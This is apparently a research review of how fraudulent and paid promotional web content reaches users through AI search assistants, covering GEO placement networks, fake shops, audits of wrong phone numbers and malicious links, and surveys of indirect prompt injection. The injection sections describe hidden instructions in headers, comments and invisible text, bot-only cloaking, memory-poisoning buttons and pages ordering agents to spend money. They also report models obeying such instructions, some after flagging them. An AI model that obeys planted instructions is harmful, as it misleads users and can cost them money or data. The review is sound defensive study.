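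Each of these files also links to between 13 and 30 others, which helps all of them rank. In *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues (2024) used those links to map the network. Over 17 months they collected 4.6 million links to PDFs on 177,835 hosts, and 2.7 million of the links returned a clickbait PDF at least once. Some of the files were on cloud storage and others were on ordinary websites. The researchers identified eight pieces of website software that probably let the attackers upload them.

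They then told 1,545 affected parties about nearly 800,000 of the files. Many owners deleted them, and the drop in their number was statistically significant. But 97 per cent of the notified websites later served clickbait PDFs that the researchers hadn't seen before. Most owners had evidently removed the files without fixing the weakness that let attackers upload them.

We can't use clickbait PDFs to estimate how common fake helpline PDFs are, because the two work differently. A clickbait PDF has no effect until somebody opens it and clicks, while a helpline PDF can mislead people once an assistant reads it and copies out the number. But both need free space on a trusted site, and Stivala and colleagues found that there is plenty of it and that asking site owners to clean up doesn't reduce it for long.

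### A network that sells rankings

*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an operation that seems to need almost no human visitors, whereas the people behind all the pages above wanted them. In this trade, known as generative engine optimization (GEO), clients pay vendors to publish promotional articles, which the researchers call placements, through accounts the vendors control on sites that assistants read. The study covers three Chinese platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; Baijiahao, which belongs to the search company Baidu; and 360kuai, which belongs to Baidu's rival Qihoo 360.

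Vendors don't publish lists of their accounts, so the researchers ordered two articles about a company they had made up and noted which accounts published them. Those accounts had also written about other clients, and they had to name them for the placements to be of any use. The researchers searched the platforms for those names, found more accounts, collected more client names from them and searched again. A language model picked likely names out of the article titles, and a vetting step removed well-known brands and generic products because searching for them would have brought in too many ordinary writers.

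An account counted as part of the network if it had posted since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of these signs of coordination:

- it promoted two or more clients;
- it used the same or a very similar title as another account for the same client;
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts doing so.

This rule is fairly loose because one sign is enough. An independent reviewer who happened to write about two of the brands could meet it.

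The search yielded 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected the articles of 2,016 of them and set aside 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts. They classed 466,357 of these accounts' articles, a little under two thirds, as placements. Nearly all of these labels are inferences, because the only articles known to be paid for are the two that the researchers ordered. In 11 per cent of the placements, the title names an identified client. For the rest, the researchers relied on the format of the title, a classifier trained on a language model's judgements, or the account's record. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89 per cent of 153 articles.

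Tang and colleagues tested the rule for accounts on a sample of 72. A person who had read the accounts' full lists of articles judged that 92 per cent of those the rule accepted belonged to the network. But 65 of the 72 accounts belonged to it, so this result is only slightly better than the 90 per cent that accepting every account would have achieved. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, though Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven is too few to tell how well it keeps innocent accounts out.

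The timing of the posts is better evidence that the accounts work together. On Bilibili, in 61.5 per cent of the weeks when an account wrote about a typical niche client, another account did so too. The figure would have been 29.4 per cent if each account's posting schedule had been shifted at random while keeping its rhythm. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded accounts they had included only because of same-day posting, so it isn't just a result of how they chose the accounts.

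Copying between platforms is even harder to explain innocently. Titles from Bilibili placements reappeared on Baijiahao 1,394 times, about half of them within an hour. Across the three platforms, the researchers found 363 pairs of accounts that regularly published under the same titles, with a typical delay of 32 minutes. Some individual accounts may be innocent, but others are clearly part of an organised operation. The operation is probably larger than these counts show, since the researchers estimate that they found about 66 per cent of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach. They based this estimate on how often the same accounts appeared in different searches.

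These accounts have few followers. The median on Bilibili is 9, against 913 for the genuine news outlets in the data. The accounts often take names that sound like news outlets or experts, and they mix reposted news with the advertising. In the main Bilibili group, 68 per cent published a placement as their first article, so most were advertising accounts from the start. Paying to reach nine followers would make little sense, so the clients must be hoping that search engines and assistants will pick up the articles.

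The articles changed as Chinese assistants began to search the web. On the main Bilibili accounts, ranked lists of products grew from 16 per cent of placements in 2024 to 57 per cent in 2025. Most of the growth came from new accounts, while older ones changed little. Of the ranked-list and buying-guide titles from 2026, 63 per cent advertise a top ten or similar, 51 per cent include the year, and half repeat the product's name. Such titles resemble what a buyer would ask and look recent. But they would work as well in ordinary search, and fewer than 1 per cent of placements that year mention an AI assistant in the title, so the timing suggests but does not establish that the articles changed because of assistants.

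The vendors can also change style quickly. Ranking titles made up 50 per cent of Bilibili placements in December 2025. After a national broadcast exposed paid rankings in March 2026, that share fell to 18 per cent by September, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common.

In a single campaign between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements for one bicycle brand under 716 different titles. Many of them described the market as "one king and four queens", with the brand as king.

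### What nine assistants cited

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants the buyers' questions: Baidu's Wenxin, Tencent's Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Metaso, 360 AI Search, ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews and Google AI Mode. They asked most of the assistants each question three times. Nine of the questions were about categories in which the network had clients, such as road bikes or liver pills. The assistants' answers to those nine questions cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could open.

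It is hard to say how many of those pages came from the network, because other sites copy its articles and some clients also get genuine press coverage. Tang and colleagues therefore used three definitions, each including the one before.

| Level | A cited page counts if | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | a network account published it | 4.5% |
| Extended | its title closely matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% |
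| Broad | its title or text names the client | 20% |

The strict figure is probably too low because it misses every copy on a site outside the three platforms, while the broad figure is probably too high because it includes an honest newspaper review of a client's bicycle. Some pages that pass the strict test may not be adverts either, since some accounts in the network turned out to be real news outlets. Excluding those outlets' pages lowers the strict share to 3.9 per cent.

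The assistants differed a lot in how often they cited the network. Wenxin cited it most, at 18 per cent on the strict definition and 38 per cent on the broad one. Over a quarter of Wenxin's citations went to Baijiahao, its own company's publishing platform. ChatGPT cited no pages that met the strict or extended definition. Its 16 per cent on the broad definition consists entirely of pages that name a client and could be genuine coverage. The paper's finding that all nine assistants cite the network therefore holds only on the broad definition.

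The ChatGPT results also come from mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers accessed through a third-party API, and the Gemini results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone using either app in October 2026 would have had a much newer model and might have seen different sources.

A citation is of little use to a client that the answer doesn't name. The researchers tested how often assistants named 14 other clients that had run long campaigns, using one question for each client and comparing it with a leading brand in its category. Eight assistants gave 334 usable answers, naming the client in 52 per cent and the leading brand in 68 per cent.

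For a niche brand, 52 per cent is remarkably close to the market leader's rate. But the 334 answers came from only 14 questions, so they provide less evidence than answers to 334 different questions would. Once the researchers allowed for this, the gap between clients and leaders was no longer statistically significant. The clients' rate also varied widely by category. The assistants named the client in at least 79 per cent of answers in five categories, but in no more than 17 per cent in four others, including cat food and air conditioners.

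In the earlier set of questions, assistants named the client in 59 per cent of answers that cited a page naming it, and in only 15 per cent of the others. This difference doesn't show that the placements caused the mentions. If a brand appeared in a model's training data, the model may include it in its search queries and so retrieve pages about it. Some of the clients also have a reputation apart from the placements. Measuring the effect of the placements would require asking the same question with and without them. The March broadcast came closer to this, because it showed a paid service getting assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist and so had no genuine coverage.

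Clients with more placements did not tend to get more mentions, which suggests that placements don't work in a simple way. Among the 14 clients, the correlation between the two was slightly negative and not significant (−0.26, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one). A separate test of 40 other clients gave −0.002.

This is awkward for vendors, who sell placement as a reliable way into AI answers, but it doesn't show that placements have no effect. A model reads only a few pages for each answer, so once a client has several good ones in the search results, another thousand may add nothing. Every client in both tests already had placements, and neither test compared them with similar brands that had none. A handful of pages may therefore be enough, which would help scammers with small budgets, or the pages may hardly matter.

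Assistants differed in how they handled the claims about the bicycle brand. Wenxin repeated the "one king and four queens" ranking in two of three runs, and more than half of the references behind its answers had the brand or the ranking in their titles. Gemini repeated the claim from an article on Bilibili. Google AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

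Assistants also did better when a client had something on record against it. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, 19 of the 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised the firm. A fifth of the answers cited at least one of the articles the network had published in the firm's defence.

### From paid rankings to fraud

Tang and colleagues classified 96 per cent of the network's placements for niche clients as promoting everyday goods and services, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly gambling, sex and counterfeits. Some of these ordinary products could still do harm, since health products make up 17 per cent and financial services 14 per cent. One page that the assistants cited ranked a brand of quercetin, a plant compound sold as a supplement, first because its "lung-clearing effect" was supposedly 87 per cent ahead. A hidden advert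 for a real product still differs from a phone line run by thieves, and a client may not know how its agency spreads the articles.

The study is relevant to fraud mainly because of the distribution system. The vendor published two articles about a company that didn't exist, so its checks can't have been thorough. A fraudster could presumably order the same service and get established accounts, tested titles and quick copying across platforms, without breaking into a university's website. The paper gives no evidence that any fraudster has done this. A vendor might refuse an article that obviously exists to spread a phone number, but a fake shop or investment scheme would look much more like its usual customers.

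Fake shops are common in search results. In *LOKI*, Paudel and Stringhini (2026) trained a model to predict which search queries bring up the most scam sites, then ran 980 of the worst on Google, Bing, Baidu and the Korean search engine Naver. Their classifier labelled 52,493 of the 271,161 websites they collected, or 19 per cent, as scams, including fake shops, cryptocurrency schemes and pet sellers. About 14 per cent of the scam sites appeared in Google's top 20 results for at least one query, and 45 per cent in Baidu's.

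As in the 2017 support-scam study, the queries were chosen because they returned bad results, so the 19 per cent figure can't be generalised to all searches. The scam label is also uncertain, because about 38 per cent of the supposed scam sites had scores from ScamAdviser, a website-rating service, that earlier researchers had accepted as good enough for a legitimate site.

The same doubt affects the paper's evidence on fake reviews, which are even harder to count than fake shops. Of the sites that the classifier labelled as scams, 5,540 had a rating on the review site Trustpilot, and 12 per cent of those ratings were "Excellent". Paudel and Stringhini think some of these highly rated sites may be honest businesses that the classifier got wrong, and others may have fake reviews that Trustpilot missed, but they can't say how many of each there are. An assistant that used the ratings to choose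 a shop would also have trouble telling the two apart.

For paid product reviews, Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bevendorff and colleagues, who examined the top-ranked sites for 7,392 searches like "best headphones" and classed 16 per cent of the sites as review farms. The study covered ordinary search results, but assistants that rely on the same results will come across the same sites.

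Recent counts of fake helplines are scarce. *Dark Sourcery* counted the brands under attack but does not report how many phone numbers were involved. *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024) counted scammers rather than pages. Its researchers lured more than 9,000 fake support agents who targeted cryptocurrency users on Twitter.

While searching for the network's clients, Tang and colleagues kept finding accounts whose titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. They treated these as a different operation and excluded 335 of them, so their citation and mention figures don't cover helpline fraud. The hotline accounts used the same platforms as the network, including the one that Wenxin cites most. The researchers asked the assistants for product recommendations, not phone numbers, so we don't know whether any of those hotlines would have appeared in an answer.

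## How common and how effective hidden instructions on web pages are

Most of the planted pages described so far contain a claim, such as a phone number or a product ranking, that an assistant may repeat. Other pages contain instructions for the assistant, a technique called indirect prompt injection. For example, a page of camera reviews might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI to praise one camera and leave out the complaints. A shopper sees only the reviews, but the model may also receive the instruction.

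*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of attacking a chatbot through the web pages it reads, three months after ChatGPT appeared. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that a hostile prompt would come from the person typing. Greshake and colleagues put instructions on web pages and tested them on Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. The instructions affected its answers even when they were invisible to the user. The model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support what the attacker had told it to say. The paper lists fraud among the likely uses, since an attacker could get a chatbot to recommend a phishing site or ask for a password. It shows that such attacks were possible but doesn't measure how often they worked.

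### Why a model can mistake a page for a command

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as a single sequence of text. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-built database stores whatever a customer types in the "name" box as a name, even if it is a command to delete records. Language models have no equally reliable boundary between the two, so an instruction in a retrieved passage can affect the answer much as an instruction from the user would.

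Developers can mark where the retrieved text begins and ends, and they can train models to give less weight to instructions inside it. Both methods help, but the markers are only text, and the model still has to determine which instructions to follow. That can be difficult because people often want an assistant to use instructions from a page, such as a manufacturer's steps for resetting a router.

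*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a small test of instructions hidden in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page and browsers don't display. Three Claude models running in a coding tool noticed the instructions on test pages and did not follow them by default. But when the user had asked them to do whatever the site directed, they followed the instructions in 7 of 9 runs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that hidden instructions are not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

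### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most thorough count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They collected typical phrases from known attacks, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and swapped in synonyms to get 3,963 search phrases. They also looked for such phrases in Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers.

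Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches by hand, judging groups of similar ones together. They accepted matches in HTTP headers automatically because the phrases have no ordinary use there. Of the 31,206 matches, 15,387 were real instructions, found on 11,722 pages.

Only the Common Crawl results can show how common the instructions are, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages that contained them. In Common Crawl, they found instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Those pages came from 285 hosts.

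The wording varied little. When the researchers grouped similar instructions into templates, 54 templates covered 95 per cent of cases. The most common one tells the model to return random numbers. Another, which tells it to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data. The security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, sees shared templates across several domains as a sign of "organized tooling". That is possible, but website owners also copy useful snippets from one another, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their own data.

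About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers never display. More than half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, and others were in code comments or in the descriptions that sites write for search engines. Even among instructions in the displayed part of a page, only 5 per cent were visible when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026. Authors had hidden most of the others, for instance by matching the text colour to the background, shrinking the text or covering it. About a third had disappeared from their pages by then.

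Fraudsters don't seem to have written most of these instructions. In the Common Crawl data, four fifths came from the site's operator, and fewer than 2 per cent were in comments or posts by users. Among the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an instruction. By contrast, many of the domains in the 2016 study of support scams lasted only a few days.

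### What the instructions are for

The researchers sorted the instructions by aim. One instruction can have several aims, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Typical order to the model | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | Produce random or endless text | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content | Don't reuse or train on this text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | Include a certain word in the reply | 3,096 | 245 |
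| Unclear | Drop the current task and do another | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | Praise this product or cite this page | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | Reveal secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two overlap. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must appear in both rows, since the two host counts would otherwise add up to more than the total. Much of the disruption therefore probably comes from site owners who want to spoil the output of companies that copy their pages. Bot detection is also mostly defensive. For example, a forum might hide an instruction to include an odd word in sign-up applications, then reject any application that contains it.

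None of the categories is consumer fraud. The closest is reputation manipulation, which makes up about a tenth of the instructions and includes orders to promote a product or give only positive reviews. Even this share depends on a few sites, one of which accounts for nearly all the orders to cite a page as an authority.

One template resembles a scam because it tells the model to send the user to a different website and then stop. It appeared 1,262 times, but all on one host, and the site's owner might have an honest reason to redirect visitors. If scammers were using explicit instructions on a large scale to plant phone numbers, we would expect more variety than this.

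A keyword search can't rule that out, though, because it misses instructions in unfamiliar wording, other languages, images or disguised characters. Common Crawl also leaves out much of social media, where fraudsters plant many of their posts. The count is therefore a minimum, and a better guide to what ordinary site owners do than to how a careful criminal would act.

Some sites also show AI visitors a different page than they show people. Tenable, a security company, built a test site that sent a page of injected instructions only to ChatGPT's search bot. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) used the same method to make a coding assistant reveal a secret key, and it worked with all three models tested. An archive such as Common Crawl may receive only the harmless version of such a site.

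### How often models obeyed

To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 with different wording, along with a page containing each one. They gave 13 models each page in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked all 5,200 responses by hand.

| Format given to the model | Followed the instruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
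| Structured snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the models followed the hidden instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models reading plain text. The closed-source models, which included OpenAI's GPT models, followed the instructions in 5 of 800 trials.

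Giving a model a page's plain text is riskier than giving it the HTML, because extracting the text removes the signs that something is hidden. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, made a fake council page about bin collections and hid six instructions in it. Text extractors ignored the styling that made the words invisible, so four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary text. A person saw an annual charge of £52, while the model received that price followed by an order to say the service was free. The HTML would also have included the code that hid the order, which is a good reason to distrust the order.

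The errors complicate this explanation. HTML and raw server responses are much longer than plain text, and some pages were too long for the smaller models. A model that fails on a page can't obey it, so the errors account for some of the improvement, but not much. Without the failed trials, the rate for HTML rises from 1.1 to about 1.4 per cent, still far below 3.9. The snapshots are better evidence because few of those trials failed, but they may also have done better because they left out some of the hidden text.

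The rate for plain text could be too low for a different reason. Extraction normally drops headers and code comments, as it dropped the comment on Saxton's page. If any of the 100 instructions were in headers or code comments, the models never received them in the plain-text trials, and the rate among the instructions they did receive would be higher.

The closed-source models explicitly identified an injected instruction in 25 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the small models. In six trials, a model pointed out the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

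These rates don't measure how often a fraudster would succeed. The researchers asked the models to summarise one page rather than find a phone number in several, and gave them the pages directly, so no search engine had to retrieve them. The instructions were also ones already on the web, including many pranks and attempts to break scrapers. Models might be more likely to follow an instruction to prefer one phone number over another, since it would fit a traveller's question much better than an order to print random numbers fits a summary.

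Purpose-built attacks can succeed more often. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without Anthropic's protections and 11.2 per cent with them. These figures aren't estimates for today's search assistants, because a browser agent has more ways to go wrong than an assistant that only writes an answer, and newer models may resist attacks better.

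### Reports from companies

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each match and then checked the results by hand. It mostly found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI away. The malicious examples were attempts to steal data or delete files, and most looked like experiments by individual site owners.

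Google reports a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but does not give the number of cases, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Andrews's search was narrower, but it produced counts. In 217 million responses from the September 2026 Common Crawl, 7,959 sites sent headers aimed at AI systems. Nearly all of these headers pointed to another file or service. Only 30 sites attempted injection, 22 of them as pranks.

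Commercial promotion is easier to find. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant recommendations in an assistant's memory. Many assistants can store facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their pages. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

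Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning". It differs from the attacks above because the order arrives in the user's own prompt, so a model that ignored every order in retrieved pages might still follow it. The effect could last well beyond one answer. According to Microsoft, all the companies were real businesses, not scammers, though one prompt promoted a domain that people could easily confuse with a well-known site. Software for making the buttons is free, so a fraudster could copy the method cheaply. Microsoft gives no success rate and says it could no longer reproduce some of the effects people had reported in its Copilot assistant.

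The clearest examples of crime come from *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to persuade AI software that checks adverts for scams to approve the advert. Shoppers would see the advert only if it passed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a checker in actual use.

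Other pages in the report instructed AI agents to spend their users' money, for example by buying running shoes or sending $5,000 to a PayPal account. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found similar pages that pushed agents towards cryptocurrency payments. These attacks need an agent that can make payments. If a search assistant can only write answers, its answer would have to persuade the user to send the money.

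Orders to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6 per cent of Unit 42's detections, orders to destroy data 14.2 per cent, and attempts to get past AI content checks 9.5 per cent. Unit 42 doesn't say how many detections there were. The instructions were in visible text in 37.8 per cent of its cases, a far higher share than Khodayari and colleagues found. The two groups used different data and detection methods, so neither figure can be assumed to represent the whole web.

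One of Unit 42's visible examples barely counts as an instruction. A site impersonating a popular betting company claimed in its footer to be the company's official site in India, and recommended itself as the only trusted source. A search for orders to ignore previous instructions would miss this text. An assistant could also repeat the claim without following any instruction if it treated the footer as accurate.

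### Instructions compared with plain false statements

In an early test of ChatGPT's search feature, The Guardian used a fake page of camera reviews (Evershed, 2024, *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*). When the page contained a hidden order to rate the camera favourably, ChatGPT did so even though the visible reviews were negative, according to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. Hidden text that contained no order could also change the answer, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*. The test is two years old, so it is weak evidence of how today's ChatGPT would respond to the same page. The effect of hidden text without an order is still the more worrying result for fraud, because resisting orders would not have prevented it.

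A scammer who wants an assistant to give out a fake helpline number has little need for hidden instructions, because the assistant only has to treat the page as accurate. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't help it identify an airline's real phone number.

An injected instruction could still help a scammer when the airline's own contact page is also in the model's context. If the scammer's page only lists a false phone number, the model has to choose between that number and the real one, while an instruction might get it to disregard the real one. But a filter may catch the instruction, or the model may notice it and warn the user about the whole page.

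Fraudsters can also beat the genuine page in other ways, such as by repeating one number across many sites, as the helpline campaigns do. If a search returns only the fraudster's pages, even a model that never obeys an injected instruction can give the traveller the fraudster's number.

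## Audits of what assistants tell users

In an audit, researchers put a fixed list of questions to assistants and count the bad answers. Published rates range from under 2 per cent to more than a third, largely because auditors count different kinds of bad answer. A wrong answer gives a phone number or web address that doesn't belong to the company. A risky answer sends the user somewhere that could harm them now or later, such as a shop that seems to sell counterfeits. A fraudulent answer leads to someone trying to steal from the user.

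### Wrong phone numbers and addresses that nobody owns

After a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given out a scam number for Chase Bank, the marketing agency Seer Interactive tested how common such errors were. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, it put 178 questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", to seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The systems supplied a number 91 per cent of the time.

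The agency then checked the numbers in three ways. When an assistant cited a page, the number appeared on that page 93 per cent of the time. Only 64 per cent of numbers matched one on the company's customer service pages, and 27 per cent matched the company's business listing on Google. The 36 per cent in the title is the share that did not match the customer service pages.

A mismatch of this kind can occur without a scam or even a mistake, because large companies have separate lines for sales, lost cards and different countries, and their support pages may not list them all. For the hotel group IHG, an AI Overview gave one number, other assistants could give a second from a complaints site, and IHG's own website lists several more by country. All of these numbers may reach IHG. To count scams, someone would have had to ring the numbers, as researchers did with technical support scammers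 in 2016.

The 93 per cent figure is more relevant to how planted phone numbers could reach users, because it means the assistants mostly copied numbers from web pages rather than inventing them. Third-party sites made up 59 per cent of the cited sources, and the most common was GetHuman, a directory of customer service contacts. Seer Interactive warns that scammers could add numbers to sites like these. That is plausible, but the agency doesn't report finding a planted number in its own sample.

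Its ranking of the assistants is hard to interpret because every score is above the overall figure of 64 per cent. Gemini came first with 89 per cent accuracy and ChatGPT last with 68, so the ranking must use some other measure or a different set of answers.

A wrong web address can be dangerous even if no scammer has been involved yet. The security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, using ordinary questions such as one from someone who had lost a bookmark. The models suggested 131 hostnames on 97 domains, according to Netcraft's July 2025 report, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. The right brand owned 64 of the domains, unrelated businesses owned 5, and the other 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but unused) or otherwise inactive.

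The widely quoted 34 per cent is 33 domains out of 97, although Netcraft also applies it to the 131 hostnames. Each domain counts once, however often the models suggested it, so the figure doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could land on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gave a bank's real address in 99 answers and an invented one in the hundredth, half of the domains it suggested would be wrong, but only 1 per cent of its answers would be.

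According to Techlicious, Netcraft didn't identify any of the 33 addresses as an active phishing site. The models also answered without searching the web, so a planted page could not have supplied the addresses at that moment. But if a model keeps suggesting an unregistered address, a fraudster can find it by asking the same question, register it and put a copy of the bank's login page there. The page doesn't need to rank in search results, because the model is already sending people to the address. Companies can't easily prevent this by buying the addresses first, because models can always come up with new variations.

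### Risky shops

Podqi, which sells counterfeit protection to brands, audited shopping answers in two rounds in September 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions Landymore quotes cover the top websites for buying a brand, whether it ships internationally and what its regional websites are. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, sold suspected counterfeits or was an abandoned domain (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*).

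Risky sites appeared in about 9 per cent of the 6,795 answers: 15 per cent of Perplexity's, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of those answers, 57 per cent (about 5 per cent of all answers) recommended the risky site as a place to shop, 34 per cent listed it without comment and 9 per cent advised against it.

ChatGPT gave most of the warnings, including them in 24 per cent of its risky answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other two must have warned shoppers in only about 3 per cent of theirs. Even so, ChatGPT showed risky sites without a warning in about 6 per cent of all its answers, compared with roughly 4 per cent for Gemini.

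The term "scam websites" in Landymore's headline is too strong for some of the sites. A counterfeiter may deliver a fake handbag, and an abandoned domain may sell nothing. Podqi includes abandoned domains because fraudsters could take them over while people are still following old recommendations. In the worst example, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

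Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The assistants may have improved, but the share could also have fallen because a fake shop went offline. The sample averaged 45 answers per brand, so one persistent fake shop could appear in many of them.

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was linking to fraudulent clones of the websites of two British retailers, the shoe and handbag seller Russell & Bromley and the home furnishings chain Dunelm. According to TechSpot, the clones took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Futurism reports that they appeared in response to a request for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags". Russell & Bromley had gone into administration that January and its official website had closed, so an assistant could no longer find the real site.

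National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, an official British warning based on Ask Silver's data, says AI recommendations were sending the clones hundreds of visitors a day. Figures for what users do after reading an answer are rare, but the warning doesn't explain how this one was measured. It also doesn't say how many questions Ask Silver asked, so the findings are closer to case reports than to an audit.

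National Trading Standards blames criminals who plant documents in models' training data. It cites research that found a small number of documents can corrupt even a large model, which shows that such an attack is possible but not that it happened here. Live search seems a likelier explanation for at least some of these clones. Four of the five addresses that National Trading Standards lists imitate Russell & Bromley. If fraudsters set them up after the company collapsed in January, the clones had little time to enter a model's training data before June.

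In *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams* (Stark, 2026), Jakub Kroustek, director of threat research at Gen, which makes Norton security software, said chatbots recommend fake shops on their own. "Nobody has to trick the chatbot," he said. Stark couldn't reproduce the recommendation in Gen's example, but repeated tests turned up at least one other shop that looked suspicious. Chatbot answers normally vary like this, and in an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

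### Links known to be malicious

Netcraft studied login pages again in June 2026, this time with assistants that search the web. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) covers answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about several of the world's largest banks and retailers. Netcraft counted only live links under an attacker's control as bad, and found them in 1.7 per cent of 2,905 answers, or about 49.

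This audit comes closest to measuring fraud in answers to ordinary questions. The rate is much lower than the 34 per cent from 2025, but that doesn't show that the assistants improved, because the earlier test counted every domain that didn't belong to the brand. None of those domains was known to be malicious, so if only known malicious domains are counted, the rate rose from zero to about one answer in sixty.

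The answers contained about seven links each, so a malicious link usually appeared alongside genuine ones. That may protect a user who compares them, but not a user who clicks the first link. In one Copilot answer, the first link led to a phishing page that imitated Wells Fargo's login portal.

Perplexity returned the most malicious results, as it had returned the most risky shops in Podqi's audit. It told Podqi that it does well in independent tests and that no service is perfectly accurate. One possible reason for the difference between assistants is that Perplexity cites a larger share of the malicious pages it finds. In an older audit, Luo and colleagues recorded which pages seven AI search engines visited and which they cited. Perplexity cited 70.7 per cent of the malicious addresses it found, while ChatGPT found more malicious pages per query but cited 13.2 per cent of the addresses.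 The tests date from around the end of 2024, so both assistants may behave differently now.

Luo and colleagues built their questions from known malicious sites. They began with about 24,000 addresses reported to three threat databases, discarded dead or unsuitable ones, and checked the rest by hand. They drew 100 from the 325 that remained. GPT-4o then turned the title and headings of each page into five keywords, and in a second test it turned the keywords into an ordinary question. The table gives the number of responses, out of 100, that cited a malicious site without a warning or a pointer to the genuine site.

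| Search engine | Keywords | Ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 10 | 18 |
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 5 |
| Copilot | 14 | 11 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 18 |
| Kimi | 32 | 40 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 29 |
| Grok | 41 | 44 |
| All seven | 24% | 24% |

The paper's headline figures are higher. It reports that 47 per cent of responses were risky, including those where malicious pages appeared only in the list of visited sites, and that 34 per cent cited harmful content, including those that cited it with a warning.

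The researchers conclude that ordinary questions generally lead to safer results than keywords. That holds for ChatGPT and Perplexity, but across all seven engines, citations without a warning fell only from 169 to 165. Most of the overall improvement came from a drop in citations that carried a warning.

Entering an address directly had a clearer effect. The researchers took 217 malicious addresses that an engine had visited but not cited and submitted each as a query. In 135 cases, the engine then cited the site without a warning. Someone who pastes in a link to check whether it is safe could therefore be reassured, as Dave Gaudreau was when he asked Meta AI about a phone number.

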